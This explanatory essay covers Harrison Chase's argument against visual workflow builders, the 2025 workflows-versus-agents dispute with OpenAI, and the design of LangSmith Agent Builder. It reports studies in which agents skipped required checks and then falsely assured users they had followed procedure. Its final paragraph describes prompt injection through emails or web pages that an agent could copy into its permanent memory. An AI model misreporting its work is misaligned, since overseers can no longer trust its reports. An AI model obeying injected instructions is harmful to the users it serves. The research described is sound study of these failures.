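# Harrison Chase's "Not Another Workflow Builder" and LangSmith Agent Builder

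## Workflows, agents and the dispute before October 2025

Harrison Chase's *Not Another Workflow Builder* is a short essay about why LangChain, the software company Chase runs, never made a visual workflow builder, a tool in which users draw an AI system as boxes (nodes) joined by lines (edges). It came out on 7 October 2025, the day after OpenAI launched such a tool. Later that month, LangChain released its own no-code product, LangSmith Agent Builder. The essay assumes readers know about a dispute Chase had started with OpenAI in April over whether developers should fix the steps of an AI system in advance or let a language model choose them.

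### LangChain and what it sells

LangChain began in October 2022 as a side project, a single Python package that Chase published from a personal GitHub account. It gave programmers ready-made parts for connecting language models to outside data and tools. ChatGPT came out a month later and the package quickly became popular, as Chase recalled in *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain* (2025). He and Ankush Gola founded the company in February 2023.

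LangChain gives away its frameworks, which include the original LangChain package, LangGraph, for writing workflows and agents in code as graphs, and Deep Agents, an agent harness (the software that runs a model's tool loop and manages planning, files and memory). According to *AI agent tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment* (Deutscher, 2026), the company's revenue comes from LangSmith, a suite of paid products for tracing, testing and running agents. LangChain says in *Enabling every company to own their intelligence* that its open-source work is where it learns what to put into LangSmith.

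In November 2026 LangChain raised $300 million at a valuation of $3 billion, more than double its $1.25 billion valuation a year earlier. CapitalG, a growth fund owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, led the round. Dina (2026) reported in *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG* that the money will go into LangSmith, which LangChain says more than 7,000 organisations use.

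Chase has a commercial interest in what he writes about agent design. LangGraph competes for developers with OpenAI's Agents SDK, a code library for building agents, and a developer who picks LangGraph is a likely customer for LangSmith. LangSmith works with any framework, however, so LangChain can also charge people who build with a competitor's, which weakens that interest.

### Two ways to build

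Chase took his distinction between workflows and agents from Anthropic's guide for developers, *Building effective agents*. In a workflow, language models and tools follow paths that the builder set in advance. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal, and its output determines each step and when the loop ends.

A customer service system can be a simple workflow. One model call sorts each incoming message as a general question, a refund request or a technical problem, and ordinary code then passes the message to the prompt and tools for that category. The model's answer affects which branch runs, but every message follows a route that the builder wrote. A coding assistant that is given a bug report can work as an agent. It opens some files, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the failures and tries again until the tests pass. Nobody can know in advance how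 many rounds that will take or which files it will touch.

In its guide, Anthropic recommended workflows for well-defined tasks, where they give consistent results, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can write out the steps in advance. Agents cost more to run, and their errors can compound from step to step. Anthropic generally advised starting with the simplest solution that works, which may be a single call to a model.

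The shorter definition of an agent that Chase used in October comes from the programmer Simon Willison, who collects definitions of the word. On 18 September 2025, in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (An LLM is a large language model.) Chase repeated this sentence word for word less than three weeks later. The loop goes back to Anthropic, whose guide had already described agents as models using tools in a loop based on feedback from their environment. Hannah Moran of Anthropic shortened this to "models using tools in a loop" at a company conference in May 2025, and Willison wrote in *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”* that he could live with it.

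OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" and a workflow as the series of steps needed for jobs such as booking a restaurant table or handling a customer's complaint. In this usage an agent carries out a workflow, whereas Anthropic and Chase treat the two as rival designs, or at least opposite ends of a range. Some of the quarrel that followed seems to come from this difference in definitions.

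### Chase's reply to OpenAI, April 2025

Chase objected to a two-paragraph note on "declarative" frameworks in OpenAI's guide. OpenAI wrote that these frameworks make developers define every branch, loop and condition upfront, as a graph of nodes and edges. It granted that the graph is visually clear, but said that it becomes cumbersome as workflows grow more dynamic and complex, and that developers often have to learn a specialised language to write it. It recommended its own Agents SDK as the flexible, "code-first" alternative. OpenAI named no competitor, but LangGraph is a graph framework, and Chase took the criticism personally. In *How to think about agent frameworks*, published on 20 April 2025, Chase (2025) admitted that the note had at first angered him, and went through it phrase by phrase.

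Chase called OpenAI's position a set of "false dichotomies" because it treated three separate questions as one. The first is about notation. A programmer can declare the structure of a system and let the software run it, or write instructions to execute in order (the imperative style). The second is whether the builder or the model picks the steps. The third is how much of the machinery a framework leaves open to the developer.

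An agent is easy to declare as a graph. One node calls the model, another runs any tool the model calls and returns the result, and a conditional edge ends the run when the model makes no more tool calls. Chase argued that this graph is just as dynamic as the same agent in the Agents SDK. LangGraph is also only partly declarative, since its nodes and edges contain ordinary Python or TypeScript. He also disputed that the Agents SDK was the imperative option. The SDK gives developers a ready-made object that takes a model, a prompt and some tools and runs the loop internally. He called this an "agent abstraction".

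Chase has the stronger logical argument. If a system has too many branches to write out, the problem is that someone chose a workflow for a job that suits an agent, and OpenAI writes elsewhere in its guide that "a deterministic solution may suffice" for jobs that don't need an agent. But the practical complaint still holds, because a large graph is tedious to write and maintain. By October, Chase was making much the same point about graphs on a canvas. He also overstated his case when he wrote that the Agents SDK allows only 10% of what LangGraph allows, without showing how he reached that figure.

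Chase thought the argument about graphs missed the real difficulty, which is turning an easily built prototype into a reliable agent. When LangChain asked people what kept them from putting more agents into production, the most common answer by far was performance quality. Chase wrote that agents fail either because the model isn't good enough or because it receives the wrong context. Context is everything the model receives at a given step, including the instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier tool calls. In LangChain's experience, the problem was very often bad context, because the user was vague, the agent lacked the right tool, or a tool returned poorly formatted results.

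Chase's main argument for workflows is that the builder decides exactly what data reaches each model call, while a packaged agent hides some of those decisions. This is a plausible explanation for why agents failed in early 2025, but Chase offered no count of failures to support it, and his company sells a product for inspecting what goes into the model.

Chase described the choice between workflows and agents as a tradeoff between predictability and agency. The more a system chooses its own steps, the less its builder can foresee what it will do. Some applications have to be predictable to satisfy regulators or keep users' trust, while others can be less so. Chase distinguished predictability from reliability, though he said they often go together in practice. A workflow can make the same mistake every time, for example. He also disliked classifying systems as either workflows or agents.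 Nearly all the systems LangChain saw in production combined the two, so he preferred to ask how "agentic" a system was, an idea he credited to the AI researcher Andrew Ng.

Chase compared frameworks by their floors and ceilings. A framework has a low floor if beginners can start quickly, and a high ceiling if experts don't outgrow it. Workflow frameworks have a high ceiling but also a high floor, because developers must write much of the logic themselves. Agent frameworks are easy to start with but inadequate for anything non-trivial. Chase says LangGraph is meant to have a low floor and a high ceiling, with ready-made agents built on top of low-level controls.

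Chase did not think ready-made agent abstractions were good enough for building reliable agents "yet (and maybe ever)". He was speaking partly from his own failure. The original LangChain package had offered a class that took a model, a prompt and tools, much as the Agents SDK did two years later. By the summer of 2023, users were complaining that the interfaces that had helped them get started now stood in their way. Chase dates the work on LangGraph to those complaints. It launched in early 2024 with a promise of no hidden prompts. In April he advised developers to treat agent abstractions like Keras, a beginner-friendly library for neural networks that sits on top of a lower-level one. They could start with the simple version as long as they could reach the lower level later.

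LangChain soon moved some way towards the simple loop. Version 1.0 of the original package, released on 20 October 2025, focuses on the tool-calling loop that Chase by then described as synonymous with agents. It runs on LangGraph and lets developers adjust the context, so it follows the Keras advice. Still, "maybe ever" suggests much more doubt about the loop than LangChain showed six months later by rebuilding its best-known package around it.

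Chase considered whether better models would make workflows unnecessary. He expected simple agents to improve and to be enough for some applications, mostly where the model had been trained on a lot of data resembling the task. Coding qualified because it is fairly generic and the large labs train for it. OpenAI's Deep Research, which plans and carries out long web searches, qualified because OpenAI had trained a model specifically for that. Most business tasks did not qualify, because they vary between companies. Chase pointed out that Airbnb, Klarna and Rakuten each handle customer support in their own way, and in April 2025 he believed that only the large labs could train a leading model for a particular task. His forecast depends on how well a model's skills transfer to tasks it wasn't trained on, which he left open.

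### The two camps

Latent Space, a newsletter and podcast for people who build with AI, treated the dispute as part of a longer contest between "Team Big Workflows" and "Team Big Model" in its post *In the Matter of OpenAI vs LangGraph*.

Team Big Model argues from experience inside the labs, where engineers had watched hundreds of hours of work on hand-tuned workflows become worthless as soon as the next model arrived. They connect this with the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that general AI methods backed by more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. OpenAI researcher Hyung Won Chung said that adding structure helps in the short term but falls behind as models scale up. Latent Space cited Deep Research and the agent product Manus as successes built with very little workflow engineering.

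In favor of workflows, Latent Space highlighted Chase's easily missed point that a developer can replace each model call in a workflow with an agent and still have an agentic system. A workflow can also remain useful after newer models replace the one it was designed for. AlphaCodium, a fixed sequence of steps for solving programming problems, came out in January 2024 and was still adding value that November, after OpenAI had released its o1 reasoning model. This is only one case, but it is evidence against the idea that every workflow is temporary. Latent Space ended up close to Chase's position and considered him remarkably balanced for someone with "obvious skin in the game". It thought the useful question was which mix of workflows and agents works best at a given time, and the answer changes with each new model.

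### OpenAI launches AgentKit

On 6 October 2025, at its DevDay conference, OpenAI released a visual workflow builder. The product was called Agent Builder, and it belonged to a set of tools named AgentKit, along with a registry for managing data connections and a kit for putting chat windows into other products. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) presents Agent Builder as a canvas on which developers drag nodes into place, connect tools, test the result and keep track of versions. It launched in beta at no charge beyond OpenAI's normal prices for model use. (OpenAI shut it down on 30 November 2026.)

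A screenshot in the announcement shows a customer-service flow. The start node leads to a guardrail against jailbreaks, messages meant to trick a model into breaking its rules. A "classification agent" then identifies what the customer wants, and an if/else node routes the request to one of three other agents, which handle returns, customer retention and information. The flow ends with a guardrail that checks for hallucinations, or invented facts. A sidebar lists other nodes, including file search, a "user approval" step that pauses for a person's consent, and a connection to outside tools through MCP (Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections).

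Four of those boxes have "agent" in their names, but the whole graph is a workflow in Anthropic's sense, and nearly the same one as Anthropic's example of routing customer queries. In its spring guide, OpenAI had warned developers that this kind of graph becomes cumbersome as workflows grow more complex. Now it argued for using one because, as workflows grow more complex, developers "need clearer visibility into how they work". Willison noticed that the press pack for the same event still defined an agent as a system that can work independently on the user's behalf.

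OpenAI aimed the product at "developers and enterprises". On stage, one of its developers took just under eight minutes to make an agent with the canvas, VentureBeat reported. The agent reads the DevDay schedule and suggests sessions to attend. The announcement mentions colleagues who don't write code mainly in two customer testimonials. Ramp, a financial technology company, said that the canvas kept its product, legal and engineering staff "on the same page", and LY Corporation, a Japanese internet company, praised it for letting engineers and subject experts work in one interface.

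Both testimonials reported large time savings. Ramp said that work which once took months had taken a couple of hours, that its revision cycles were 70% shorter, and that its purchasing agent went live in two sprints (fixed periods of development work, often two weeks each) instead of two quarters. LY Corporation said it had built and run its first multi-agent workflow in under two hours. OpenAI chose which customers to quote, and neither company explained how it had measured the time or what it was comparing against. Judging by Ramp's numbers, it took a few hours to get something onto the canvas and then perhaps a month before anyone could use it.

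## Chase's argument against visual workflow builders

Chase wrote in the October essay that people had been asking LangChain for a visual workflow builder since the company's first days, and that it was among their most common requests. LangChain left building one to others, such as n8n, Flowise and LangFlow, which built visual tools on top of its software.

Chase assumes that no-code builders are meant to let people without technical training make agents. Companies want this because many are short of engineers, and because the people who know what an agent should do are often not engineers. He mentions that programmers also use a canvas to sketch what they will later code, but sets this use aside. His argument overlooks the value of a diagram that technical and non-technical staff can share, as lawyers and engineers did at Ramp.

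He then classifies AgentKit, n8n, Flowise and LangFlow as visual workflow builders, "not agent builders". In a workflow, the complicated logic is in the graph, whereas an agent keeps it in the prompt and has a simple structure of a prompt and some tools. This distinction fits most of what people draw on a canvas, but it is too neat because OpenAI's canvas includes agent nodes. A user could place a single one, give it tools and have something close to the no-code agent that Chase prefers. In October he sorts products into two categories, although in April he had preferred to ask how agentic a system was.

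Chase has two complaints about visual builders. They are still too hard for the average non-technical user, although companies make them for a mass audience. And once a task passes a certain level of complexity, which he thinks happens quickly, the user has to manage "a mess of nodes and edges". He gives each complaint a sentence or two and no evidence. He then matches tools to tasks:

| Complexity of the task | Best tool, according to Chase |
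|---|---|
| Low | No-code agent |
| Medium | No-code workflow, made in a visual builder |
| High | Workflow in code |

Chase associates high complexity with lots of branching, parallel steps and modular parts, but he offers no example task for any row. He concedes the middle row to the visual builders and says that many of the companies making them have found real demand. He also writes that they help non-technical users "build fantastic things", which seems to conflict with his complaint that such users find them hard.

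### The squeeze

Chase thinks visual builders are losing ground to agents on one side and code on the other. His argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Making an agent without code is easier than making a workflow without code.
2. Simple agents are already reliable enough, or nearly so, for low-complexity tasks.
3. Better models, harnesses and interfaces will let these agents handle harder tasks.
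4. Diagrams become unmanageable beyond some level of complexity, and the only real alternative is code.
5. Models are making code cheap to produce, so more people will be able to choose it.
6. The range of tasks for which a visual builder is the best tool will therefore shrink.

Chase's complaint about large diagrams is his only unqualified claim about the present. He is more careful about simple agents, which he says are "getting reliably good enough", and about ease of use, writing that agents "should be" easier to create. He also predicts that agents will become more capable and code will become cheaper, but he gives no dates. A company that was happy with n8n in October 2025 is therefore not evidence against him, and his own table recommends a visual builder for some work.

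### One task built three ways

LangChain lists email triage among the jobs people gave LangSmith Agent Builder during the private preview. In this invented example, a small firm has a shared inbox for customer questions, invoices, meeting requests and everything else.

The firm needs seven boxes on a canvas. One starts the flow when an email arrives, one has a model classify it, and one sends it down one of four lines. Each line ends in a box that drafts a reply, forwards the invoice to accounts, proposes a meeting time or archives the message.

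An agent does the same job with a paragraph of instructions and tools for reading mail, drafting, forwarding, archiving and checking a calendar. The model reads each email and picks the tools. A programmer can also write the workflow shown on the canvas as code, with one model call that returns a category and a four-way branch that runs the matching function.

At this size all three work, and Chase would choose the agent. The firm then adds five yes-or-no questions: whether the sender is a major client, whether the message is urgent, whether it arrived outside office hours, whether it has an attachment, and whether a colleague has already replied. Each question doubles the number of possible routes, so *n* questions turn 4 routes into 4 × 2ⁿ, and five questions turn them into 128.

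The diagram is smaller if each answer just adds an action, such as texting the manager about urgent mail, because the lines can rejoin afterwards. Each question then needs two boxes, an if/else and an action, and the whole flow has 17 boxes. If the right action depends on the combination of answers, the lines can't rejoin, and the full tree has 124 if/else boxes and 128 endings. Most real flows would be somewhere in between.

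A programmer faces the same 128 combinations but can list them in a table and write a test that covers each one. The person writing the prompt adds about five sentences instead. When a major client sends an urgent invoice at midnight, the model determines how to handle it, without anyone having decided that case in advance.

### Large diagrams

Research on business process models, which are flowcharts of how an organisation does its work, supports Chase's complaint about size. According to Column 2's *BPM Milan* (2008), a blog report on a conference talk, bigger models have more errors and are harder to understand. Mendling, Reijers and van der Aalst (2009) drew seven guidelines from research on errors and understanding. According to Column 2's *Process model comprehension*, one of these is to split any model with more than 50 elements into subprocesses, and Reijers suspected the limit should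 be lower, perhaps 20 to 30. The 17-box email flow is under that limit, but the full tree is far over it.

Visual tools for connecting devices have the same problem. *Conversation-Based Complex Event Management in Smart-Spaces* (2018) notes that in Node-RED, a visual tool often used for smart homes, a dozen rules can be enough to force the user to scroll.

But the guideline about subprocesses can also be used against Chase's argument. A user can put part of a large diagram behind a single box, much as a programmer puts part of a program into a function. Chase lists modularity as a reason to prefer code, but he doesn't explain why a canvas can't be modular too.

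Code still has some practical advantages. *Low-Code Programming Models* (2022) points out that visual languages depend on their own editors, so users can lose ordinary search and tools for comparing versions. The paper also supports Chase's complaint about beginners, since it finds that visual languages are not always self-explanatory and are better suited to "semi-developers". However, a canvas can rule out syntax errors.

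### Complexity inside a prompt

Writing a workflow as a prompt removes the boxes, but the rules still have to be spelled out. Three weeks after the essay, Sproul and Crowder (2025) acknowledged in LangChain's *Introducing LangSmith’s No Code Agent Builder* that all of an agent's complexity is "pushed into the prompt". They called writing effective prompts the hardest part of building agents, because good prompts need detail and most people have no practice at writing them.

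In a later podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, Chase agreed that the level of complexity stays the same and is "just in natural language". He also said that developers can't know what an agent does until they run it, so they revise the prompt much more often than they would revise code. For example, when he set up his own email assistant again in LangSmith Agent Builder with the same starting prompt and tools, it was worse than the old one because it lacked the memories the old one had built up, and he still hadn't fully switched.

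Models can also make mistakes when following rules. *SOP-Maze* (2025) tested them on written business procedures, including wide ones with an average of about 58 possible endpoints. The models often took the wrong branch. In procedures with long chains of steps, they skipped some steps because they wrongly treated the conditions for moving on as already met.

Chase's best reply in the essay is to concede that an agent's prompt can be "pretty complex" and claim only that the structure around it is simple. Someone who has never drawn a flowchart can still explain a job to a new colleague and correct mistakes in the same language. This is a convincing argument that agents are easier to start building, but a much less convincing one that they are easier to get right.

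### How far simple agents can go

Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, compared the two designs on 19 tasks, using DeepSeek-V3.1 for both. They wrote a fixed workflow in Python for each task, then gave an agent loop the same tools and let it choose its own steps. The workflows scored 0.64 on average and cost $0.70 per hundred tasks, while the agents scored 0.56 and cost $1.66.

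The agents still won seven of the tasks. Most of these were short problems, such as working out a date or reading a small table, although one was a retail customer-service test. The workflows did much better on questions about financial data (0.75 to 0.32) and tax rules (0.50 to 0.15). This roughly matches Chase's table, which puts agents ahead on easy tasks and coded workflows ahead on hard ones. But the comparison was somewhat unfair to the agents, because the team had spent weeks tuning the workflows and the agents' prompt didn't include the procedures written into the workflows.

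In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) ran 703 simulated customer-service conversations to compare two ways of having a model follow a company's written procedures. One design put the whole procedure in a single prompt, while the other used a state machine that gave the model one step at a time and chose the next step by fixed rules. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 0.564 with the single prompt and 0.717 with the state machine. The two designs scored almost the same (0.871 and 0.873) when the customer supplied all the information and every tool worked. When a tool failed, the single prompt scored 0.511 and the state machine 0.857. An agent can therefore look reliable in a demonstration where everything works and then do much worse when a tool fails.

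The prediction that better models will raise the ceiling has good support. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, ran 15,475 trials on 13 business procedures. They gave four models the procedure either in full in the prompt or one step at a time from a server. They counted a model as following the procedure if it called at least half the expected tools. With the full prompt, the small model Ministral 3 8B did so in 76% of trials and the much more capable Kimi K2.5 in 95%. Step-by-step delivery raised the share of trials in which Ministral both followed the procedure and answered correctly from 61.0% to 67.5%. Kimi's share went from 85.5% to 83.8%, a difference within the noise. As Chase would expect, a fixed path adds less to the accuracy of the result as models improve.

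Chase later told Sequoia Capital that long-running agents are best used to produce first drafts for a person to review, because they aren't reliable enough to leave alone. An email agent fits this description if it drafts replies but doesn't send them.

### Other reasons to fix the path

Complexity is the only variable in Chase's table, but even a simple task may need a fixed path. Schabert and Peters tested several procedures, including one for vetting business customers. When the prompt contained the whole procedure, Kimi made none of the required checks in 48% of the cases it answered correctly. A correct guess doesn't meet a firm's obligation to verify a company's details. When models received the procedure one step at a time, the share of correct answers that bypassed it fell to between 0% and 8%, depending on the model.

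The agent's account may not reveal the problem. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tested agents that had to follow a long handbook of rules. Gemini 3.5 Flash asked an insurer to approve a treatment without opening the lab report it was supposed to check, then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. Nearly every failed run ended with a similar assurance.

Workflows can also be faster. *Separating Intelligence from Execution* (2026) describes a 67-step job on a cluster of servers that a workflow engine finished in under 45 seconds. An agent reasoning at every step would have taken an estimated 30 to 60 minutes. But in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people running agents in production or pilots, and 66% could accept response times of minutes or longer.

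Those people cared about control. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a human intervened. Reliability was the main difficulty in development. Pan and colleagues ran their study from April to November 2025, the period in which Chase wrote both essays.

The evidence on cost is less clear. Kumar and colleagues found workflows cheaper, but in Schabert and Peters's trials the step-by-step method cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much as putting everything in the prompt. A fixed path saves money when ordinary code does the routing, but it can waste money when the model has to fetch each instruction separately.

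Chase acknowledges this tradeoff in the October essay. He argues that builders want reliably good outcomes, which neither predictability nor autonomy guarantees. That is a fair answer for sorting email, but it fails for the vetting procedure, where carrying out the checks is part of the outcome.

### Code for people who can't read it

Chase expects cheap code generation to let more people build complex workflows. However, somebody still has to notice when the generated code is wrong.

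Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in AI-written data analyses. The participants got plain-language explanations of the code, repeated warnings that the AI made mistakes, and the offer of a bonus for the best performers, but they didn't catch any of the flaws consistently, and all of them missed some serious ones. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Five of the ten noticed, compared with eight of nine in a new group that saw the explanation as separate steps. The samples are tiny and the AI was an older model, but the result is some evidence against Chase's argument, because a diagram also shows separate steps.

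Asking the model to test its own work doesn't solve this. As *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out, when AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests aren't independent evidence, and the user has to check them too.

Code generation can also help visual builders, since a model that can write a workflow's code can probably draw its diagram too. Adams's *The Workflow Builder You Deserved (Magic Mode)* describes a tool in which users ask for a workflow in chat, see the proposed changes in green and red, accept or reject them, and click into the nodes to adjust the details.

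Chase could reply that a diagram drawn by a model becomes just as tangled as one drawn by hand. He also claims only that more people will manage with code, not that everyone will, and he names better generation of workflows and agents as one of the two problems worth solving next. These points are reasonable, but a non-programmer with a complex workflow would still have no good way to inspect it.

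### Whether the middle shrinks

Chase overlooks that better models also help visual builders. If a single agent node can replace ten ordinary boxes, the diagram gets smaller and the canvas can handle a harder task than before. Chase's advice in April to put agents inside workflows supports this. He would presumably ask why anyone should keep the remaining boxes, and the vetting procedure is one reason.

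The middle row could also lose half its range of tasks and still gain customers if companies automate ten times as much work. Chase gives no figures for how many tasks belong in each row or how fast the boundaries are moving, so the essay is hard to test as a market forecast. It works better as an explanation of what LangChain wanted to build, which is how he introduces it.

### What changed between April and October

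Much of Chase's position stayed the same. In April he expected workflows to remain "simpler, cheaper, faster, and better" for some applications, and in October he still recommended coded workflows for the hardest problems.

In April, Chase's test for trusting a simple agent was whether its training data resembled the task, but by October the task only had to be low in complexity. One firm's rules for sorting its inbox are simple but unique to that firm, so they would probably fail the April test and pass the October one. Chase doesn't mention the change, although he links to his earlier defence of workflows and jokes about the irony of having written it against OpenAI.

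Chase (2025) gave his reasons in *Deep Agents*, a post from 30 July. He wrote that a plain tool loop tends to produce "shallow" agents that can't plan long tasks. Claude Code, Deep Research and Manus used the same loop but added a detailed prompt, a planning tool, a file system and subagents, helper agents that each take on part of the job. Chase later dated his change of mind to June or July 2025, when he saw those products taking off, and credited both better models and better software around them.

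In *Agent Frameworks, Runtimes, and Harnesses*, Chase (2025) describes that software, the agent harness, as coming with "batteries included". The "simple" agent of October is therefore simple mainly for its user, because much of the engineering is hidden. In April he had accepted ready-made agents only if developers could access the layer underneath. Deep Agents meets that condition for programmers, since it runs on LangChain's lower-level frameworks, but people who chose a no-code agent because they can't program can't use that access.

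## LangChain's no-code Agent Builder and how it works

LangChain opened a private preview of LangSmith Agent Builder on 29 October 2025, three weeks after Chase's essay. A user describes a job in chat, without drawing a diagram, and gets an agent that does it. The company has since released the product to everyone, renamed it LangSmith Fleet, and added many controls over what the agents can do.

### From Open Agent Platform to Fleet

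LangChain had already released a no-code tool, Open Agent Platform, in May 2025. It was an open-source web interface for creating and managing LangGraph agents. LangChain promised in the announcement that building with agents would be "as easy as drag, drop, and connect". That sounds like the visual builders Chase criticised five months later, although the listed features suggest that users picked an agent's tools and data instead of drawing its steps.

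Setting up the platform required a programmer's skills, although LangChain said it would suit people without technical expertise. According to The Stack's *LangChain's open source AI agent builder is accessible but advanced*, users had to copy two sample agents into a LangGraph account, configure environment variables, create a project on the database service Supabase to handle logins, deploy a server for retrieving documents, and enter the address of an MCP server. Sproul and Crowder later called the platform an "early iteration" of LangSmith Agent Builder.

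Agent Builder went into public beta on 2 December 2025. LangChain wrote in *LangSmith Agent Builder now in Public Beta* (2025) that it had "skipped the if-this-then-that canvas". The beta let users connect their own tools through MCP, copy agents colleagues had made, and call an agent from other software. Agent Builder became generally available on every LangSmith plan on 13 January 2026.

In February LangChain added a general agent called Chat, which can use every tool in a company's workspace. LangChain's *New in Agent Builder* (2026) gives the example of asking it to summarise the week's support tickets and draft an update for the team. The user corrects the result until it is right, then presses a button to turn the conversation into a recurring agent. This is probably an easier way to start than describing a job in the abstract, because the user can see the agent's mistakes before scheduling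 it.

LangChain renamed LangSmith Agent Builder to LangSmith Fleet on 19 March 2026. It told customers in *Agent Builder is now LangSmith Fleet* that this was "a naming change only", and their existing agents kept working. But LangChain's launch post, *Introducing LangSmith Fleet* (2026), also announced new ways to share agents and control their access to other software. LangChain explained that when agents are this easy to create, "the hard part shifts to managing them".

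In June 2026, LangChain gave the agents an isolated virtual computer for running code and handling files, according to its *June 2026* newsletter. Since July, users have been able to add an agent to Slack with one click (LangChain, *LangSmith Cloud changelog*, 2026). In late November, the company's page for *The Agent Lake* still listed Fleet among its products, described as "Agents for the whole company".

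LangChain changed its pricing on 1 October. It now chooses the models and offers them in three tiers, Fast, Pro and Max. It bills in usage units, and the number charged depends on the tier and the amount of text the agent processes. An organisation on the free plan gets 7 units a month, and once they run out its agents stop until the next month or an upgrade. The Plus plan includes 37 units a month before extra charges begin. In January LangChain advertised that customers could bring their own model, but those who need to do so now have to contact its sales team. Having LangChain choose the model saves users a technical decision, but the company may also change the model behind a tier, so an agent whose logic is all in a prompt could start behaving differently without anyone having edited it.

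### Making an agent

Every agent has a prompt and some tools, and most also need a trigger, which is an event or schedule that starts a run. Some also have subagents. In the original version, the user described the goal and the system asked follow-up questions. It used the answers to write the prompt, connect the tools and set the triggers. The system was itself an agent, and the prompts it wrote were often several paragraphs long.

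The small firm with the shared inbox could start by typing a request for help sorting its email. The builder might ask which customers count as major clients and whether it should send replies or only draft them. It would then write instructions covering those cases, connect the mail and calendar tools, and set the agent to run whenever an email arrives. Someone at the firm would still have to log in to those accounts and test the agent.

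LangChain uses the questions to address the problem Sproul and Crowder had identified, that most people don't know how much detail a prompt needs. The questions help with details the user knows but wouldn't think to mention, though they help less with cases that neither the user nor the builder foresees, such as the urgent invoice at midnight.

LangChain changed this process in July 2026. A new agent now starts blank and configures itself, pausing at key points to consult the user. Afterwards it can add or remove tools and rewrite its own instructions, but it can't change its name, its description or the channels that start it. People who don't want to describe a task can start with a template, such as an executive assistant or an agent that screens job applicants.

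### What Deep Agents does

A plain tool loop adds every tool result to the model's context, so a long search can fill that context with material the model no longer needs. Deep Agents can save tool results as files and summarise earlier work, and it also provides a planning tool and subagents. In *How we built Agent Builder's memory system*, Chase (2026) credits Deep Agents with making complicated agents possible without code, because the user only supplies a relatively simple configuration.

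His example is a recruiting agent that LangChain uses internally. The main agent works out with the user what kind of candidate to look for, then starts a subagent that searches LinkedIn for about 50 people. The configuration consists of the main instructions, one subagent and a connection to a LinkedIn search tool. The agent also keeps three job descriptions, which it has updated during its searches.

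Since an agent is a set of files, Chase wanted users to be able to move it to Deep Agents on their own computer, or to another company's harness such as Claude Code. A programmer could then take over an agent that has outgrown the no-code product. The move may take some work because LangChain uses its own format for the list of tools.

### Memory as files

LangChain gave Agent Builder memory from the start, which Chase says was not an obvious choice. General assistants such as ChatGPT handle many unrelated tasks, so what they learn in one conversation may not help in the next. But an agent that triages email does the same job every day, and without memory, its user would soon tire of repeating the same corrections.

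The main memory file is AGENTS.md, which holds the agent's core instructions and goes into the prompt on every run. Skills are separate files with instructions or facts for particular kinds of task, and the model opens them only when a task requires them. In *How to Use Memory in Agent Builder*, Jacob Talbot of LangChain (2026) describes his writing agent, which has core instructions for voice and style and a separate skill for each product. The agent looks up a product's details only when it writes about that product.

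A third file, tools.json, lists the tools the agent may use. LangChain invented its own format for this file so that users could select a few tools from an MCP server, because giving the model all of them could overload its context.

LangChain keeps all this in a Postgres database but presents it to the model as a folder of files. Models are already good at reading and editing files, so they need no special memory tools, and a database is easier for the company to run.

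Chase sorted these files using categories from COALA, a research paper on agent memory. Procedural memory, the rules for how to act, is in AGENTS.md and tools.json. Semantic memory, or facts about the world, is in the skills and other reference files. The product launched without episodic memory, a record of what the agent had done. Chase planned to add it by giving agents their past conversations as files. By July 2026, Fleet had a tool that loads previous conversations.

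To show how the memory grows, Chase describes an agent that starts with one instruction, "Summarize meeting notes." In the first week it writes paragraphs, the user asks for bullet points, and the agent adds that preference to AGENTS.md. In the second week it uses bullet points without a reminder. The user then asks for action items in a separate section at the end, and the agent records that too. After three months, with no manual edits by the user, the file has rules for different kinds of meetings and notes on the people who attend them. For example, the summary for an engineering lead focuses on technical details, and meetings shorter than ten minutes get only the key points.

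This is an attractive way to write a specification because people often find it easier to say what is wrong with a draft than to describe a good one in advance. But the agent has to make a mistake before the user can correct it. For example, Chase's finished file includes a rule to redact sensitive information from customer meetings. If the agent learned that rule the same way it learned to use bullet points, it must first have written a summary that included the sensitive information.

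### Where the memory went wrong

Chase says the hardest part was writing the prompts that tell an agent how to manage its memory, and one member of a small team worked on them full time. Agents failed to save things they should have remembered, saved others they should have ignored, and put too much in AGENTS.md that belonged in skills.

Some agents wrote invalid files, such as a tools.json that listed servers incorrectly. LangChain fixed this by checking each file before saving it. If the check fails, the software rejects the file and returns the error to the model, which can try again.

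A harder problem was that agents added details without drawing general rules from them. Chase wanted his email assistant to ignore sales pitches from companies he didn't know. Instead of writing one rule to ignore them all, it began listing each vendor by name, so every new vendor would need another entry.

No file check will catch this, because the list is valid. To address it, Chase told the agent to tidy its memory, and he planned a background process to review conversations about once a day. Talbot advises users to read their agent's instructions occasionally and correct wrong assumptions. This is good advice, but it asks non-technical users to do a kind of debugging.

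### Approvals and records

Users can set each tool to Auto, which lets the agent use it freely, or Ask, which makes the agent pause until someone approves or rejects the action. The firm with the shared inbox might let its agent draft replies on its own but require approval before it sends one. The software enforces this pause, so it is more reliable than an instruction in the prompt, which the model may not follow.

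Until a fix around the start of July 2026, a subagent could call a tool that needed approval and the run would finish without showing the request. It's unclear from LangChain's changelog whether the tool ran anyway in those cases. Requiring approval also doesn't make an agent do a step it has skipped, so it wouldn't have helped with the missing checks in Schabert and Peters's vetting procedure.

LangChain also requires approval for changes to memory, largely to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in material it will read, such as an email or a web page. An instruction that affects one run may do limited damage, but if the agent copies it into AGENTS.md, it becomes part of the prompt for every later run.

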